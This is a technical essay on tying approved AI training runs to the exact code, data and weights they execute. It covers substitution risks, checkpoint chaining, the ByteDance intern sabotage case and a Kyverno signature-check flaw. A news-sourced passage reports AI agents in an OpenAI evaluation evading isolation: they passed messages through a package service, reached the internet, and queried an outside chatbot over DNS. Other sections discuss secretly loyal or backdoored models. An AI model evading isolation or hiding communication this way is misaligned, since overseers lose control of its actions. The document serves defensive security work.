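# Binding an approved training job to the code and data that actually run

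## What approvers sign and what a training job runs

A large AI training run is a computer program that runs for days or months on hundreds or thousands of accelerators (chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks) and produces a set of numbers, the model's weights. Because such a run is expensive and may produce a dangerous system, a developer can require people other than the researcher in charge to approve it beforehand. These approvers read and sign a manifest, which lists the job's code, settings, data, starting weights, computing budget and outputs.

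After the approvers sign, a program called a scheduler starts the job, perhaps days later, on machines that fetch the code, data and weights from several servers. Any of these can change in the meantime, and the job fetches some of them only after it has started. The job that runs may therefore differ from the one the approvers signed for, even if every signature is genuine and the scheduler verifies them all.

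Companies that release ordinary software have a similar problem. *Deploying Code*, a chapter by Spradlin, Lodato and colleagues in Google's handbook on secure systems, argues that the receiving environment should verify what is about to run, and not only who started the deployment, because that person may make a mistake or intend harm. The chapter leaves out changes that happen after deployment. Those changes are harder to handle for a training job than for a web service, because a training job reads most of its input after it has started and may start many times.

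### From request to restart

A researcher begins with a request specifying the purpose of the run, the model, the data, and the number of accelerators. The researcher or a tool turns the request into a manifest, which in practice is a text file of field names and values. The approvers review and sign the manifest. The researcher then submits it to the scheduler, which checks the signatures and queues the job until enough machines are free.

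When a training job starts, each machine downloads a container image from a server called a registry. The image is a packaged file system with the program and the libraries it needs, and the machine starts the program inside it. The program combines built-in defaults, settings files, command-line flags and environment variables (values that the surrounding system passes to a program) into its final settings, called the resolved configuration. It then loads a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model weights and of the optimizer's state, the running record the training algorithm keeps for each weight. After that, it opens the dataset and begins to train.

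Data loading continues throughout the run. Helper processes read the next batch from shared storage while the accelerators work on the current one. The program periodically saves a new checkpoint because, with thousands of accelerators, some hardware will fail before the run ends. After a failure, the scheduler relaunches the containers and the program resumes from the last checkpoint it can find. A three-week run can therefore involve dozens of starts, and at each one the machines may download the image, work out the settings and load weights again.

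### Digests, tags, signatures and the check-to-use gap

A digest is a short value that a cryptographic hash function computes from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest for a file of any size, and changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated digest. An attacker who wants to replace a file that approvers have already accepted must find a second file with the same digest, which takes about 2^256 attempts. An attacker who prepares both files before the review, a harmless one to show and a harmful one to run, needs about 2^128 attempts, which is still infeasible.

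In 2017, researchers at Google and at CWI in Amsterdam carried out the easier attack on an older function, SHA-1, by producing two different files with the same SHA-1 value. This matters for manifests because Git, the version-control system most developers use, has long identified each commit, or saved version of source code, by a SHA-1 value. Git's developers have since added detection of that attack, but a cautious developer would still put a SHA-256 digest of the source code beside the commit in the manifest.

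A digest identifies a file exactly but gives no assurance about its contents. An approver who signs a dataset's digest without examining the data has approved whatever it contains. Spradlin and colleagues likewise say that a code reviewer who does not understand a change and does not ask its author about it is rubber-stamping.

A tag is a readable name, such as `train-lm:stable`, for a container image or a version of code. The registry keeps a table that maps each tag to a digest, and the tag's owner can edit the entry. The contents behind a folder path or a name like "latest" can also change while the name stays the same.

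A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from a message with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. When the signer signs a manifest, the message is the manifest's text. If that text includes a file's digest, the signature indirectly fixes the file too, since nobody can find a different file with the same digest. If it includes a tag instead, the signature fixes the tag's name but not what the tag refers to.

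Even when every input has a digest, an input can change between being checked and being used. This interval is called the check-to-use gap, and it can be longer than expected. For example, a checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights takes up 980 gigabytes if it stores 14 bytes per weight: two for the working copy, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that a common optimizer keeps. At an assumed reading speed of one gigabyte per second, a single process needs about 16 minutes to compute the checkpoint's digest. If the training program then reopens the file on shared storage, anyone who can write there has had those 16 minutes, plus any time the job waited afterwards, to replace the part that the checker had already read. One remedy is to copy the file to storage that nobody else can write to, compute the digest of the copy and load the copy. Another is for the program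 to compute the digest over the same bytes that it loads into memory, and refuse to continue if the value is wrong.

### The example job

Suppose a developer wants to improve a coding assistant by further training an existing model of 70 billion weights on a fixed collection of code. The middle column below is a manifest for this fictional run, "the example job". The right-hand column is a weaker manifest that a busy team might write for the same run. The digests are invented and shortened.

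| Field | The example job | Weak version |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | digest `7c1e…a940` | tag `train-lm:stable` |
| Source code | commit `4be1…d07c` | branch `main` |
| Settings | digest of the resolved configuration, `e03b…5f12` | settings file `code-70b.yaml` |
| Dataset | digest of the list of data files, `19d8…c6b7` | folder `/shared/corpora/code/` |
| Starting checkpoint | digest `b52a…0e3d` | `/shared/models/base/latest` |
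| Permitted network destinations | dataset store, checkpoint store, log server | cluster default |
| Compute cap | 2,048 accelerators for 21 days | same |
| Output location | `/runs/example-job/` | same |
| Expiry | 28 days after the last signature | same |

To get a digest of the resolved configuration before the run exists, someone has to do a trial start that combines all the settings, writes them out in a fixed order and stops. The output has to leave out values that differ between machines, such as host names, or the digest will never match. For the dataset digest, a tool computes a digest of each data file, lists those digests, and computes a digest of the list. A machine can then verify a single file as it reads it, without reading the whole dataset.

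Reviewers read source code, but machines run an image built from source code, and neither the source commit nor the image digest proves that this image came from that commit. A provenance record, which is a signed statement of how an artifact was made, would connect the two, and in-toto and SLSA supply standard formats for it. Spradlin and colleagues advise recording both an identifier and a cryptographic hash for every input, the identifier to confirm that it came from the right place and the hash to fix its contents. A full version of the example job would include both.

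The compute cap is 1,032,192 accelerator-hours (2,048 × 21 × 24). It limits how much training a diverted job could do, provided the scheduler adds up the hours across every launch that uses the manifest. Otherwise a researcher could exceed the cap by submitting the same signed manifest twice. The expiry date stops anyone from reusing the approval months later.

### Five ways the weak version can diverge

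In each of these cases the weak manifest stays exactly as the approvers signed it, and the scheduler's signature check succeeds.

The container image is the simplest case. On Monday the approvers inspect the image behind `train-lm:stable`. On Tuesday a colleague fixes a bug, builds a new image and moves the tag to it, which is a normal use of a tag. On Thursday the job starts with an image that no approver has seen. If the tag moves again, a restart in the second week may load a third image. The example job avoids this because its machines request the image by its digest and reject any other contents.

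Fixing the image does not fix all the code, because a job can also use runtime fetches, which are code or data that it downloads, or reads from shared storage, after it has started. A start-up script inside the image may install the newest version of a library from an internal package server. The image digest still matches when the library changes, because the script stays the same. The example job's list of permitted destinations omits the package server, so the installation fails and the researcher has to put the library into the image, where the digest covers it. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), recommends a strict allowlist for AI agents' network access where possible, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored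 gateway.

An allowlist restricts which servers a job can reach, but it doesn't control what those servers hold, and a job can sometimes get past it. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models wrote files to Artifactory, the service the company used to bring in software packages. The models used it to pass messages between agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and reached the internet through it. The article doesn't suggest that another job installed a doctored package. Still, a package service that accepts writes from the jobs it supplies is a poor basis for fetching packages by name without a digest.

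In the other incident, on 20 September, an agent in a training task sent questions to an outside chatbot through the training environment's DNS, the system that translates network names into addresses. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. A list of three permitted destinations therefore restricts a job's traffic only to the extent that the network enforces it, including for DNS.

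Differences between the approved settings and those a job runs with are harder to notice. The weak manifest points to a file, `code-70b.yaml`, but flags and environment variables can override it even if nobody edits it. A researcher could launch the job with one extra variable that adds a folder of training data or turns off a filter. Spradlin and colleagues consider a service's configuration as critical to its security as its code, yet they observe that engineers who would never build a production program from a locally modified copy of the code may change a setting without any review. They give the example of a flag in GCC, a compiler that turns source code into programs. The flag lets a user redefine arbitrary symbols in the source and so completely change what the program does. Whoever verifies the program must therefore verify the flags as well. This is why the example job includes a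 digest of the resolved configuration, which the program should compute at every start, after the last override has taken effect.

A typical data-loading program reads every file it finds in a given folder. A file someone adds after the review therefore goes into the training mix, and a file someone replaces goes in under its old name. Checking the digest in the example job detects both changes, but only if the check happens at the right time. A single check at the start leaves a check-to-use gap of up to three weeks for the files the job reads last. Checking each file against the signed list as the job reads it reduces the gap to almost nothing, as long as the loading program passes on the same bytes it checked.

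The checkpoint may be the most awkward of the five. "Latest" is often a small file or link that a training program rewrites whenever it saves, so it changes if the team behind the base model keeps training. An attacker could also point it at a model with a hidden behaviour, which further training on program code might well leave in place. Checkpoint formats that rely on Python's pickle module add a second danger, because they can execute code when a program loads them. Someone who swaps such a checkpoint can therefore also run their own code in the training job.

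The digest in the example job covers only the checkpoint from which the run first starts. After a hardware failure on day nine, the run has to resume from a checkpoint that did not exist when the approvers signed, so the manifest could not have included its digest. The developer needs another rule to cover this case. For example, the rule could allow the job to resume only from a file that the same job wrote to its own output location, with a digest that the job recorded at the time in a log that others cannot edit. The link between the approval and the run would then depend partly on whatever protects the log and the output folder, as well as on the approvers' signatures.

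### Who might cause a divergence

Most of these changes could happen by accident. Spradlin and colleagues treat a well-meaning engineer who builds from unreviewed code and an outsider who has taken over an engineer's account as the same problem, because the same controls catch both. Plans should also cover insiders who act deliberately, because a training run could produce an AI system that is secretly loyal to them. In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that such systems are one way a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. A run approved for an ordinary purpose, such as training a coding assistant, would be a convenient place to create one. The people best placed to divert the run are those who already have access to it, and what they can do depends a good deal on the kind of access they have.

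A researcher who can launch jobs normally has other permissions too, which may include uploading images, writing to shared folders and choosing flags. Those permissions may be enough to make all five substitutions under the weak manifest. In the example job, where every digest is enforced, the researcher has to get the harmful material past the reviewers inside the approved code or data. Code review makes this harder, but Spradlin and colleagues acknowledge that it does not stop insiders who collude, or an outsider who controls several insiders' accounts. A developer can narrow the researcher's options further with workload identity, which gives the credentials for reading data to the running job instead of the person who launched it.

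A cluster administrator, by contrast, controls the software that does the comparing, and so can replace a file after the check, log in to a machine and alter the program in memory, or install a scheduler that always reports a match. Staff could also get around the checks through emergency procedures that let them skip the checks during an outage, and Spradlin and colleagues suggest logging and auditing to guard against this. They rate locking down an automated system against its own administrators and users as the most challenging of their basic recommendations, and they leave the details out of their chapter. In general, they advise listing every way an administrator could make a change without review, such as logging in to the machine directly, and finding a countermeasure for each.

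In the example job, the administrator is therefore part of the trusted base, meaning the people, software and hardware that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. Trusted execution environments are meant to remove the administrator from this base. They are hardware-isolated areas whose memory the host's operators should be unable to read or alter.

Someone with physical access to the machines, such as a technician at a rented data centre, can attach probes to the memory, swap a drive, or try to extract the keys a chip uses to sign its reports. Hardware isolation that stops an administrator working through software may not stop these physical attacks.

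### What is public about approval in late 2026

Public documents contain a fair amount about who approves frontier AI work, but much less about how an approval is tied to a particular job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞, a model moves to the next stage only after a safety review that evaluates both the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, may check the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. These roles resemble those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board committee provides oversight.

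Training takes place during the research stage, and the stage review then decides whether the finished model may leave its sandbox. Anyone who swapped the data or the starting weights would have done so long before that review. The review might still catch the result if the tests happened to bring out the hidden behaviour. According to the news site, OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring during research. The site's account includes no step that compares the job that ran with an approved description.

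In an earlier post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, of a kind familiar to regulators in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI presents full safety cases as an aspiration, and was then still working on a framework to codify the practice.

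The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA comes closest to a rule about starting a run. Under one of its practices, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, senior leaders must be satisfied with the level of risk before an organization starts or restarts a training run, an evaluation or a deployment. A lawyers' summary in the National Law Review adds that a structured risk assessment should come first and that one assessment can cover several runs. Sharing an assessment is sensible for a laboratory that launches many similar jobs, but it makes the approval less specific to each job. The summary also says that after an incident, operators should rebuild from verified model weights, code, container images and tool configurations, but it lists no equivalent check for a job that starts normally.

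NIST, NSA and CISA also wrote the guidance for a different danger, incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. A footnote classes the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed, so the agencies would not treat them as the primary cause of such an incident. The same exclusion seems to apply to a model with loyalties that an insider trained into it.

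OpenAI's *Control Room* introduces the closest thing to a link between an approval and a running job, a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop them. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI requires a link to an approved safety case for every research job that involves agentic inference, meaning that a model produces outputs in order to act on a task. When a researcher starts such a job, its code requests a unique job ID from Control Room. The job sends this ID with every request for model output, and the inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor raises an alarm, Control Room marks the ID as terminated and the outputs stop within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the engine rejects all requests.

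OpenAI put the stop mechanism in the inference engine because it considers research code too decentralized and changeable to host critical protections. Those traits also make it hard to know what a job ID stands for. Raj says the ID identifies a launch and links it to a safety case, but describes no check that the launch's code, settings, data and weights match those described in the case. Two launches with different images could presumably cite the same case. The example job might fall outside the system altogether, because it trains on a fixed collection of program code without requesting model output, so Control Room would have no inference requests to refuse.

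## ByteDance's sabotaged training jobs in 2024

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with his team's training jobs. Nothing public suggests that approvers had signed a manifest for those jobs, so the case does not test whether manifests work. It is still useful because the intern had roughly the access researchers need for their work, and former colleagues have since described which parts of the jobs they believe he changed.

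### What ByteDance, the intern and his colleagues say

ByteDance dates the interference to June and July 2024, according to TechNode. The story became public on 18 October. According to ChinaTalk's *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, messages in several WeChat groups alleged that hacked code had spread to more than 8,000 training chips and that the losses might exceed tens of millions of US dollars. ByteDance replied the next day. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reports that the company confirmed that an intern had been dismissed for the interference but called both figures "seriously exaggerated". It also said the intern's actions had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models.

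In an internal notice of 5 November, ByteDance wrote that the intern, surnamed Tian, had tampered with code and caused significant waste. It added a motive, dissatisfaction with how the team allocated resources. Later that month, a court in Beijing's Haidian district accepted the company's lawsuit, which sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Tian had repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigations, according to a local newspaper's unnamed source cited in Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*.

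凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that the court has since awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected both its larger damages claim and its demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026. IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that Tian lost all his wages under the ruling. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of wages plus some legal costs, so the award and the lost wages may overlap. The text of the judgment is not public, so it is unclear exactly what the court found he did.

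Tian Keyu, who now runs a start-up, gave his version of events in a podcast on 12 October 2026. He admitted to stopping or stalling another intern's program about five times over roughly ten days, and said the intern had been taking computing resources from others. He denied "poisoning" any model or touching anyone else's experiments.

The more technical allegations come from former colleagues. In 2024 they rested on posts in a GitHub repository by people who claimed to have worked with Tian. After the podcast, a longer account appeared with names attached. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), a column that compares this account with Tian's version and ByteDance's notices, counts five named supporters. 凤凰网科技 checked the backgrounds of three and found that two were joint first authors of Goku, a ByteDance video-generation project. This makes it more likely that they witnessed the events, but it does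 not confirm their claims about the code, and no court is known to have ruled on them. The former colleagues also say the interference began in March, three months before the period ByteDance gives.

### Which checks would have failed

According to the colleagues, training for Goku at first stopped every day or two, and later it could hardly run for two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching the jobs around the clock. 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an opinion column, explains that the team assumed these were the sporadic faults that large runs always have. One machine out of a hundred running the same program would malfunction, and restarting it would fix the problem. The colleagues say that Tian attended the meetings about these faults.

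On 30 July someone noticed altered code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, the software library that most researchers use to train neural networks. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The table compares the changes that the colleagues allege with the fields of the example job.

| Alleged change | Effect on training | Field that should expose it |
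|---|---|---|
| Weights of a text encoder, a model that turns prompts into numbers | An image generator learned from corrupted inputs | None as written; the manifest needs a digest for every weight file |
| PyTorch's data-loading code | Machines disagreed about how to divide the data, and nobody could repeat a run | Container image, if something checks the running copy |
| PyTorch's optimizer code | The model got worse while the logs looked normal | Container image, on the same condition |
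| Processes stopped at random | Jobs crashed or hung | None |
| Checkpoints with hidden access to the machines | Later interference could start automatically | Starting checkpoint, for the first load only |

Checks of the settings and datasets would have given false reassurance. The example job's resolved configuration includes the size of each training step and the seed, a number that fixes the random order of the data. If the colleagues are right, both values could have been correct in the configuration while the altered library used different ones. No data file had to change, so every dataset digest would have matched. A manifest can catch such changes only if its code fields cover all the code that runs.

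No field in the manifest covers stopping a job, which is essentially the only conduct that Tian admits. The manifest describes what may run, so a developer needs other controls, such as permissions and logs, to restrict who may halt or log in to someone else's job. These controls also matter for the manifest because a crashed job has to restart and read a checkpoint, and a person who can crash the job can choose when that happens.

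Sabotage of this kind produces symptoms, but someone trying to train a secret loyalty into a model would try to keep the job running smoothly and its measurements normal, which would give colleagues much less reason to look at the code. A team that needed four months to find the cause of constant crashes probably wouldn't find a change designed to go unnoticed by watching the training curves.

### Code and weights outside the image

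An image digest covers the files in a container image when a machine downloads it. When the machine starts a container from the image, it normally adds a writable layer on top, and anyone with enough rights inside the container can edit the libraries there. These edits don't change the image's digest, because they are stored in the writable layer. A job that starts a new container from the same image at every launch loses the edits and gets a clean copy of PyTorch. If a researcher keeps one container open for weeks, anyone's edits to it remain.

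The image digest doesn't cover folders on shared storage. The machine attaches them when the container starts, and to the program they look like any other folder. Suppose the example job's settings add `/shared/lib/` to the places where Python looks for libraries. Python uses the first match it finds, so a copy of PyTorch in that folder could run instead of the one in the image. The image digest would still match, and so would the digest of the resolved configuration, since it covers the folder's name but not its contents.

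Weights have the same weakness, because few teams would put a text encoder of tens of gigabytes inside a container image. According to 虎嗅网, the colleagues say that members of the group could read and write files in each other's folders, which saved them from duplicating terabytes of data. They say the first project affected was LlamaGen, an image generator, and that its team fixed the problem by downloading the text encoder again, without learning what had been wrong. If the team had compared the digests of the old and new copies, they would have known that the file had changed. Downloading a model again by name is not always safe either, because the owner may rename the repository and a stranger may then register the old name.

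A developer could prevent most of this by mounting shared folders read-only, loading libraries only from the image, and listing a digest for every weight file, including those of auxiliary models. But researchers have good reasons to change library code. 虎嗅网 points out that people who debug large training jobs routinely patch PyTorch. They could still do this in their experiments, but an approved run would accept a patch only as part of a new image that the approvers have signed. Each fix would therefore require a rebuild and another review. A team like Goku's, which ByteDance set up two months after OpenAI announced its video generator Sora, would probably have resented the delay.

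### Checkpoint files that can run code

PyTorch has traditionally saved checkpoints with Python's pickle module. Loading a pickle file can run code, because the file's instructions for rebuilding Python objects can call functions. If a training job loads the file in the ordinary way, that code runs with all the job's permissions. Checkpoints are therefore a plausible way to gain the hidden access that the colleagues allege, although nobody has tested that allegation in public.

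PyTorch's developers have since restricted what a checkpoint can do. A restricted loading mode accepts only a short list of harmless object types, and version 2.6, released in January 2025, made this mode the default. A few months later, the developers disclosed that in earlier versions, a malicious file could run code even in the restricted mode. Version 2.6 had already fixed this flaw, but a job with an older copy of PyTorch in its image would still be vulnerable.

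Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes models, designed safetensors, a file format that contains no instructions to carry out. The file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header is plain text listing each tensor, or array of numbers, with its name, number type, shape and position in the file. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The loader checks that the listed positions fit the file and copies the numbers into memory. An attacker might still find a bug in a loader, but a loader this simple has fewer places for one.

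The safetensors format does not protect against the wrong weights. A corrupted text encoder would still load without an error, because its weights are valid numbers. Besides weights and optimizer state, a program resuming a run needs its position in the dataset and the state of its random number generators, which it may keep in a small pickle file beside the safetensors files. A manifest should therefore restrict the format of every file in a checkpoint.

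The program also has to finish checking a pickle file's digest before it interprets the contents, because interpreting them can run malicious code.

### What a signature on a model proves

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group with contributors from Google, NVIDIA, IBM and others, recommends that model makers sign claims about their models. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) separates three kinds of claim. An integrity claim gives the model's digest, a provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and a property claim attributes some quality to it, such as a benchmark score. The signature shows who made the claim, but not whether it is true. CoSAI leaves users to decide which signers to trust, and to trust a signer less after a false claim.

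An integrity claim for the example job's starting checkpoint would show the approvers that they have the file the base model's team released. They would need a provenance claim to know what data that team used. A property claim that the model passed a test for hidden behaviours would be only as useful as the test.

CoSAI recommends OpenSSF Model Signing, a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. The signer lists the digest of every file in the model, much as the example job does for its dataset, and signs the list. (CoSAI calls this list a manifest, but it describes files rather than a training job.) To verify the model, a user checks the signature and compares the files on disk with the list. A single list for the whole model also prevents someone from combining genuine weights with a genuine settings file from another version. In the conference talk *From Model to Trust*,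 Maruseac (2025) proposed extending the method to datasets and other associated files.

Companies already use these signatures on finished models. According to CoSAI, NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI argues that signing completely eliminates the risk that a compromised distributor alters a model on its way to the user. That seems right as long as the user knows which signer to expect and verifies the signature. But if the colleagues are right, somebody at ByteDance altered the text encoder after it had arrived, so a check straight after the download would have passed. CoSAI also advises checking just before the program loads the model from disk into memory, and only that check would have caught the change.

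A valid signature also doesn't show that a model is the one the approvers chose. A team that signs everything it makes will have signed failed experiments and outdated versions. Someone could put one of these, with its valid signature, at `/shared/models/base/latest`. A job with the weak manifest would load it even if the training program required the team's signature. The example job would reject it because its manifest specifies the digest `b52a…0e3d`.

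CoSAI suggests short-lived certificates to limit the damage when signing keys leak. They would not have helped in the attack on SolarWinds, a software company, which CoSAI cites as a case where a leak let attackers sign malicious files. According to investigators, the intruders changed the software while SolarWinds was building it, and the company then signed the result with its own key. Similarly, someone could alter a training job while it runs, and a signing service that works correctly would then sign the resulting checkpoint.

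### Restarting from a checkpoint that nobody approved

The digest in the manifest covers only the first start, but interruptions force large runs to resume from later checkpoints. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of training on about 16,000 accelerators, 419 of them unexpected. At the same rate per accelerator, the example job would have about 23 interruptions in its three weeks. Meta's other 47 interruptions were planned, for reasons that included updates to the settings or the dataset. A team can therefore use a restart to deliberately change what the approvers signed, in which case the restart should need an amended manifest.

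CoSAI describes signature chaining, in which signed statements link a model to the models it came from. A developer can apply the same idea within a run. In the version below, the example job saves a checkpoint every 5,000 batches, and a signing service writes and signs a record for each checkpoint. The digests are again made up.

| Record | Checkpoint | Previous checkpoint | Code (image) | Data range |
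|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `3f70…c1d9` | `b52a…0e3d` | `7c1e…a940` | batches 1–5,000 |
| 2 | `91be…4407` | `3f70…c1d9` | `7c1e…a940` | batches 5,001–10,000 |
| 3 | `d8c2…6ea5` | `91be…4407` | `7c1e…a940` | batches 10,001–15,000 |

Record 1 lists the approved starting checkpoint as its predecessor, which ties the chain to the manifest. The data ranges refer to the signed list of data files, in the order the approved settings determine. Each record should also include the digests of the manifest, the resolved configuration and the previous record.

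Suppose a machine fails just after the third checkpoint, and before the restart someone replaces the file with a model that has a hidden behaviour. The program reads the file, computes `5a0d…77f1` instead of `d8c2…6ea5`, and stops. If the attacker edits record 3 to show the new digest, the record's signature no longer verifies. Substituting an earlier checkpoint also fails. Even if the attacker got a signed record for a different second checkpoint, record 3 would still list `91be…4407` as its predecessor.

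An attacker could instead delete record 3 and its file, so that the job resumes from the second checkpoint. The remaining chain would have no break, so to detect that it is too short, the program needs to check a log that the signing service can add records to but nobody can remove them from. The log should preferably be on machines that the cluster's administrators do not control. It would also reveal a fork, meaning two records that cover the same batches. Teams sometimes go back to an earlier checkpoint when training becomes unstable, so someone has to find out whether a fork came from that or from an attack.

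Verifying a checkpoint at every restart takes little time if the machines share the work. A single process needs about 16 minutes to read the example job's 980-gigabyte checkpoint. Over 23 restarts, that would leave 2,048 accelerators idle for about six hours and use a little over 1 percent of the compute cap. If 256 machines with eight accelerators each verify only the part they load, each reads less than four gigabytes, which takes about four seconds if the storage can serve them all at full speed. The digest in the record would then be the digest of a list of parts, as in OpenSSF Model Signing.

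The entries in the code column are only as reliable as the method that produced them. If the signing service copies `7c1e…a940` from the manifest, it will write the same value even after someone edits PyTorch inside the running container. The job will keep producing bad checkpoints, and every record will verify. To detect the edit, the service would have to examine the libraries the program has actually loaded, which is difficult for software on a machine the attacker may control. Similarly, the data range should come from the program that checks each data file as the job reads it, rather than from the manifest.

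Someone with the signing key could substitute a checkpoint without altering the job. They could take the second checkpoint, train it on other machines with data they chose, and save the result as the third. They would then sign a record listing the new file's digest, `91be…4407` as the predecessor, the approved image, and batches 10,001–15,000. Every check would succeed, because the digests cannot show whether the stated code and data produced the third checkpoint from the second.

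The log makes it harder to forge a record afterwards, because the forgery would contradict the record already there, but it cannot prevent a forged record from being logged first. A developer can keep the signing key away from researchers by giving it to a separate service that signs only for running jobs, but the administrators of that service could still misuse it. Moving the key into a trusted execution environment would make misuse harder, but would require trusting the hardware. An outsider who doubts a record could also repeat the training between two checkpoints and compare the results, which tests the record without relying on the signer's honesty.

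## Image tags and packages that changed after review

In the ByteDance case, former colleagues allege that someone edited code on machines already in use. Unreviewed code can also reach a job through an ordinary download. A manifest or start-up script refers to an image, package or model by name, and someone can change what that name points to between review and launch.

### How a machine fetches a container image

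An image's full name can have four parts, most of them optional. The invented name `registry.example/train-lm:stable@sha256:7c1e…a940` contains the registry, the image's own name, its tag and its digest, in that order. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, assumes Docker's public registry if the name doesn't include one, according to the *Images* page of its documentation. If a name has both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes uses only the digest to download the image. A manifest can therefore keep the tag `stable` for human readers, but approvers shouldn't rely on it, because the download would succeed even if the tag had never pointed to that digest.

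An image consists of layers, which are archives of files that the machine stacks on top of one another. The bottom layer might hold the operating system's files, the next one PyTorch, and the top one the training program. A short text file called the image manifest, which is different from the manifest that approvers sign, lists the layers and the image's settings. The Open Container Initiative (OCI), which maintains the standard format for images, requires each entry to include the item's type, size and digest. The image's digest is the digest of this text file.

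To fetch the example job's image, a machine requests `7c1e…a940` from the registry, computes the digest of the text it receives, and stops if the two differ. It then downloads the layers and compares each one with its entry in the list. If someone had altered a file in the PyTorch layer, the layer would no longer match its entry, and updating the entry to match would change the digest of the list. As OCI points out, this works even with an insecure source, as long as the digest arrives securely. A malicious registry could refuse to deliver the image, but it couldn't substitute a different one without the machine detecting it.

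Because the weak manifest names the image by its tag, `train-lm:stable`, the machine must first get the tag's current digest from the registry. It then makes the same comparisons against that digest, so they succeed for any image the tag's owner chooses.

Stored copies of an image can also leave one job running two versions. By default, Kubernetes downloads an image with a tag like `stable` only if the machine has no copy yet. Suppose someone moves the tag to a new image in the second week of the run, and then one of the job's 256 machines fails. The replacement machine has no copy, so it downloads the new image, while the other 255 restart with the old one. The Kubernetes documentation warns about such mixtures. An operator can make every machine check the registry at each launch, but then the restart would move all 256 to an image that no approver has seen.

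### Images for several types of processor

A registry can use an image index to offer versions of an image for different processors, such as x86 and Arm, under a single name. The index is another short text file, which lists the digest of the image manifest for each processor type. If the digest in the approvers' manifest belongs to the index, the machine fetches the index, checks it against the signed digest, finds the entry for its own processor, and requests that image manifest by the digest in the entry. The approvers' signature still covers the result, because each file contains the digest of the next.

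An operator can break this chain by looking up the second digest separately. NVIDIA's *Supply Chain Verification*, a guide for users of its AICR software, advises getting the processor-specific digest from the index they have already pinned rather than from the tag. If the tag moved between the two lookups, the second digest would belong to a different release. A loosely written signature check might still accept it, since the publisher signed that release too.

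An index also makes it less clear what the approvers have examined. If `7c1e…a940` is the digest of an index with two entries, an approver who tests the image on an x86 laptop has not tested the Arm version that the cluster may run. NVIDIA attaches each image's software inventory to the processor-specific digest, so a search under the index's digest returns nothing. If a machine's log records the processor-specific digest, say `2d94…b8e1`, a checker without the index will find a mismatch with the signed manifest even when nothing is wrong. On a cluster with only one type of processor, it is simpler to put the processor-specific digest in the manifest.

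### A signature check that looked up the tag twice

Some clusters convert tags to digests automatically with a policy engine, a program that examines each job before the cluster accepts it. The engine looks up the tag and writes the digest into the job's description. Kyverno, a policy engine for Kubernetes, can also reject images without a valid signature. In versions 1.8.3 and 1.8.4, it looked up the tag in the registry twice, once to verify the signature and once to get the digest. A malicious registry, or a malicious proxy between the cluster and the registry, could return a different result the second time (Kyverno, 2022).

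The reviewer in this case was a program, which would have checked a signed image while the cluster ran an unsigned one. The tag could be changed to point to a different image, and the gap between check and use lasted only from one request to the next.

Ben Hirschberg of the security company ARMO found the flaw through testing and reported it on 14 December 2022. Version 1.8.5 fixed it a week later. According to *Kyverno CVE-2022-47633 affecting image verification* (2022), an article by Kyverno's main maintainer, Nirmata, versions before 1.8.3 did not have the flaw. A routine update of Kyverno, which was meant to protect the cluster, could therefore make the cluster vulnerable.

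Kyverno recommends that clusters accept images only from trusted registries. This blocks an untrusted proxy, but it doesn't help if an attacker takes over a trusted registry, which the announcement lists as another way to exploit the flaw. A digest in the signed manifest protects against both attacks, because both requests then specify the same contents. A scheduler for training jobs could easily repeat Kyverno's mistake by verifying the image behind `train-lm:stable` and then letting each machine look up the tag again.

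### Version tags that led to new code

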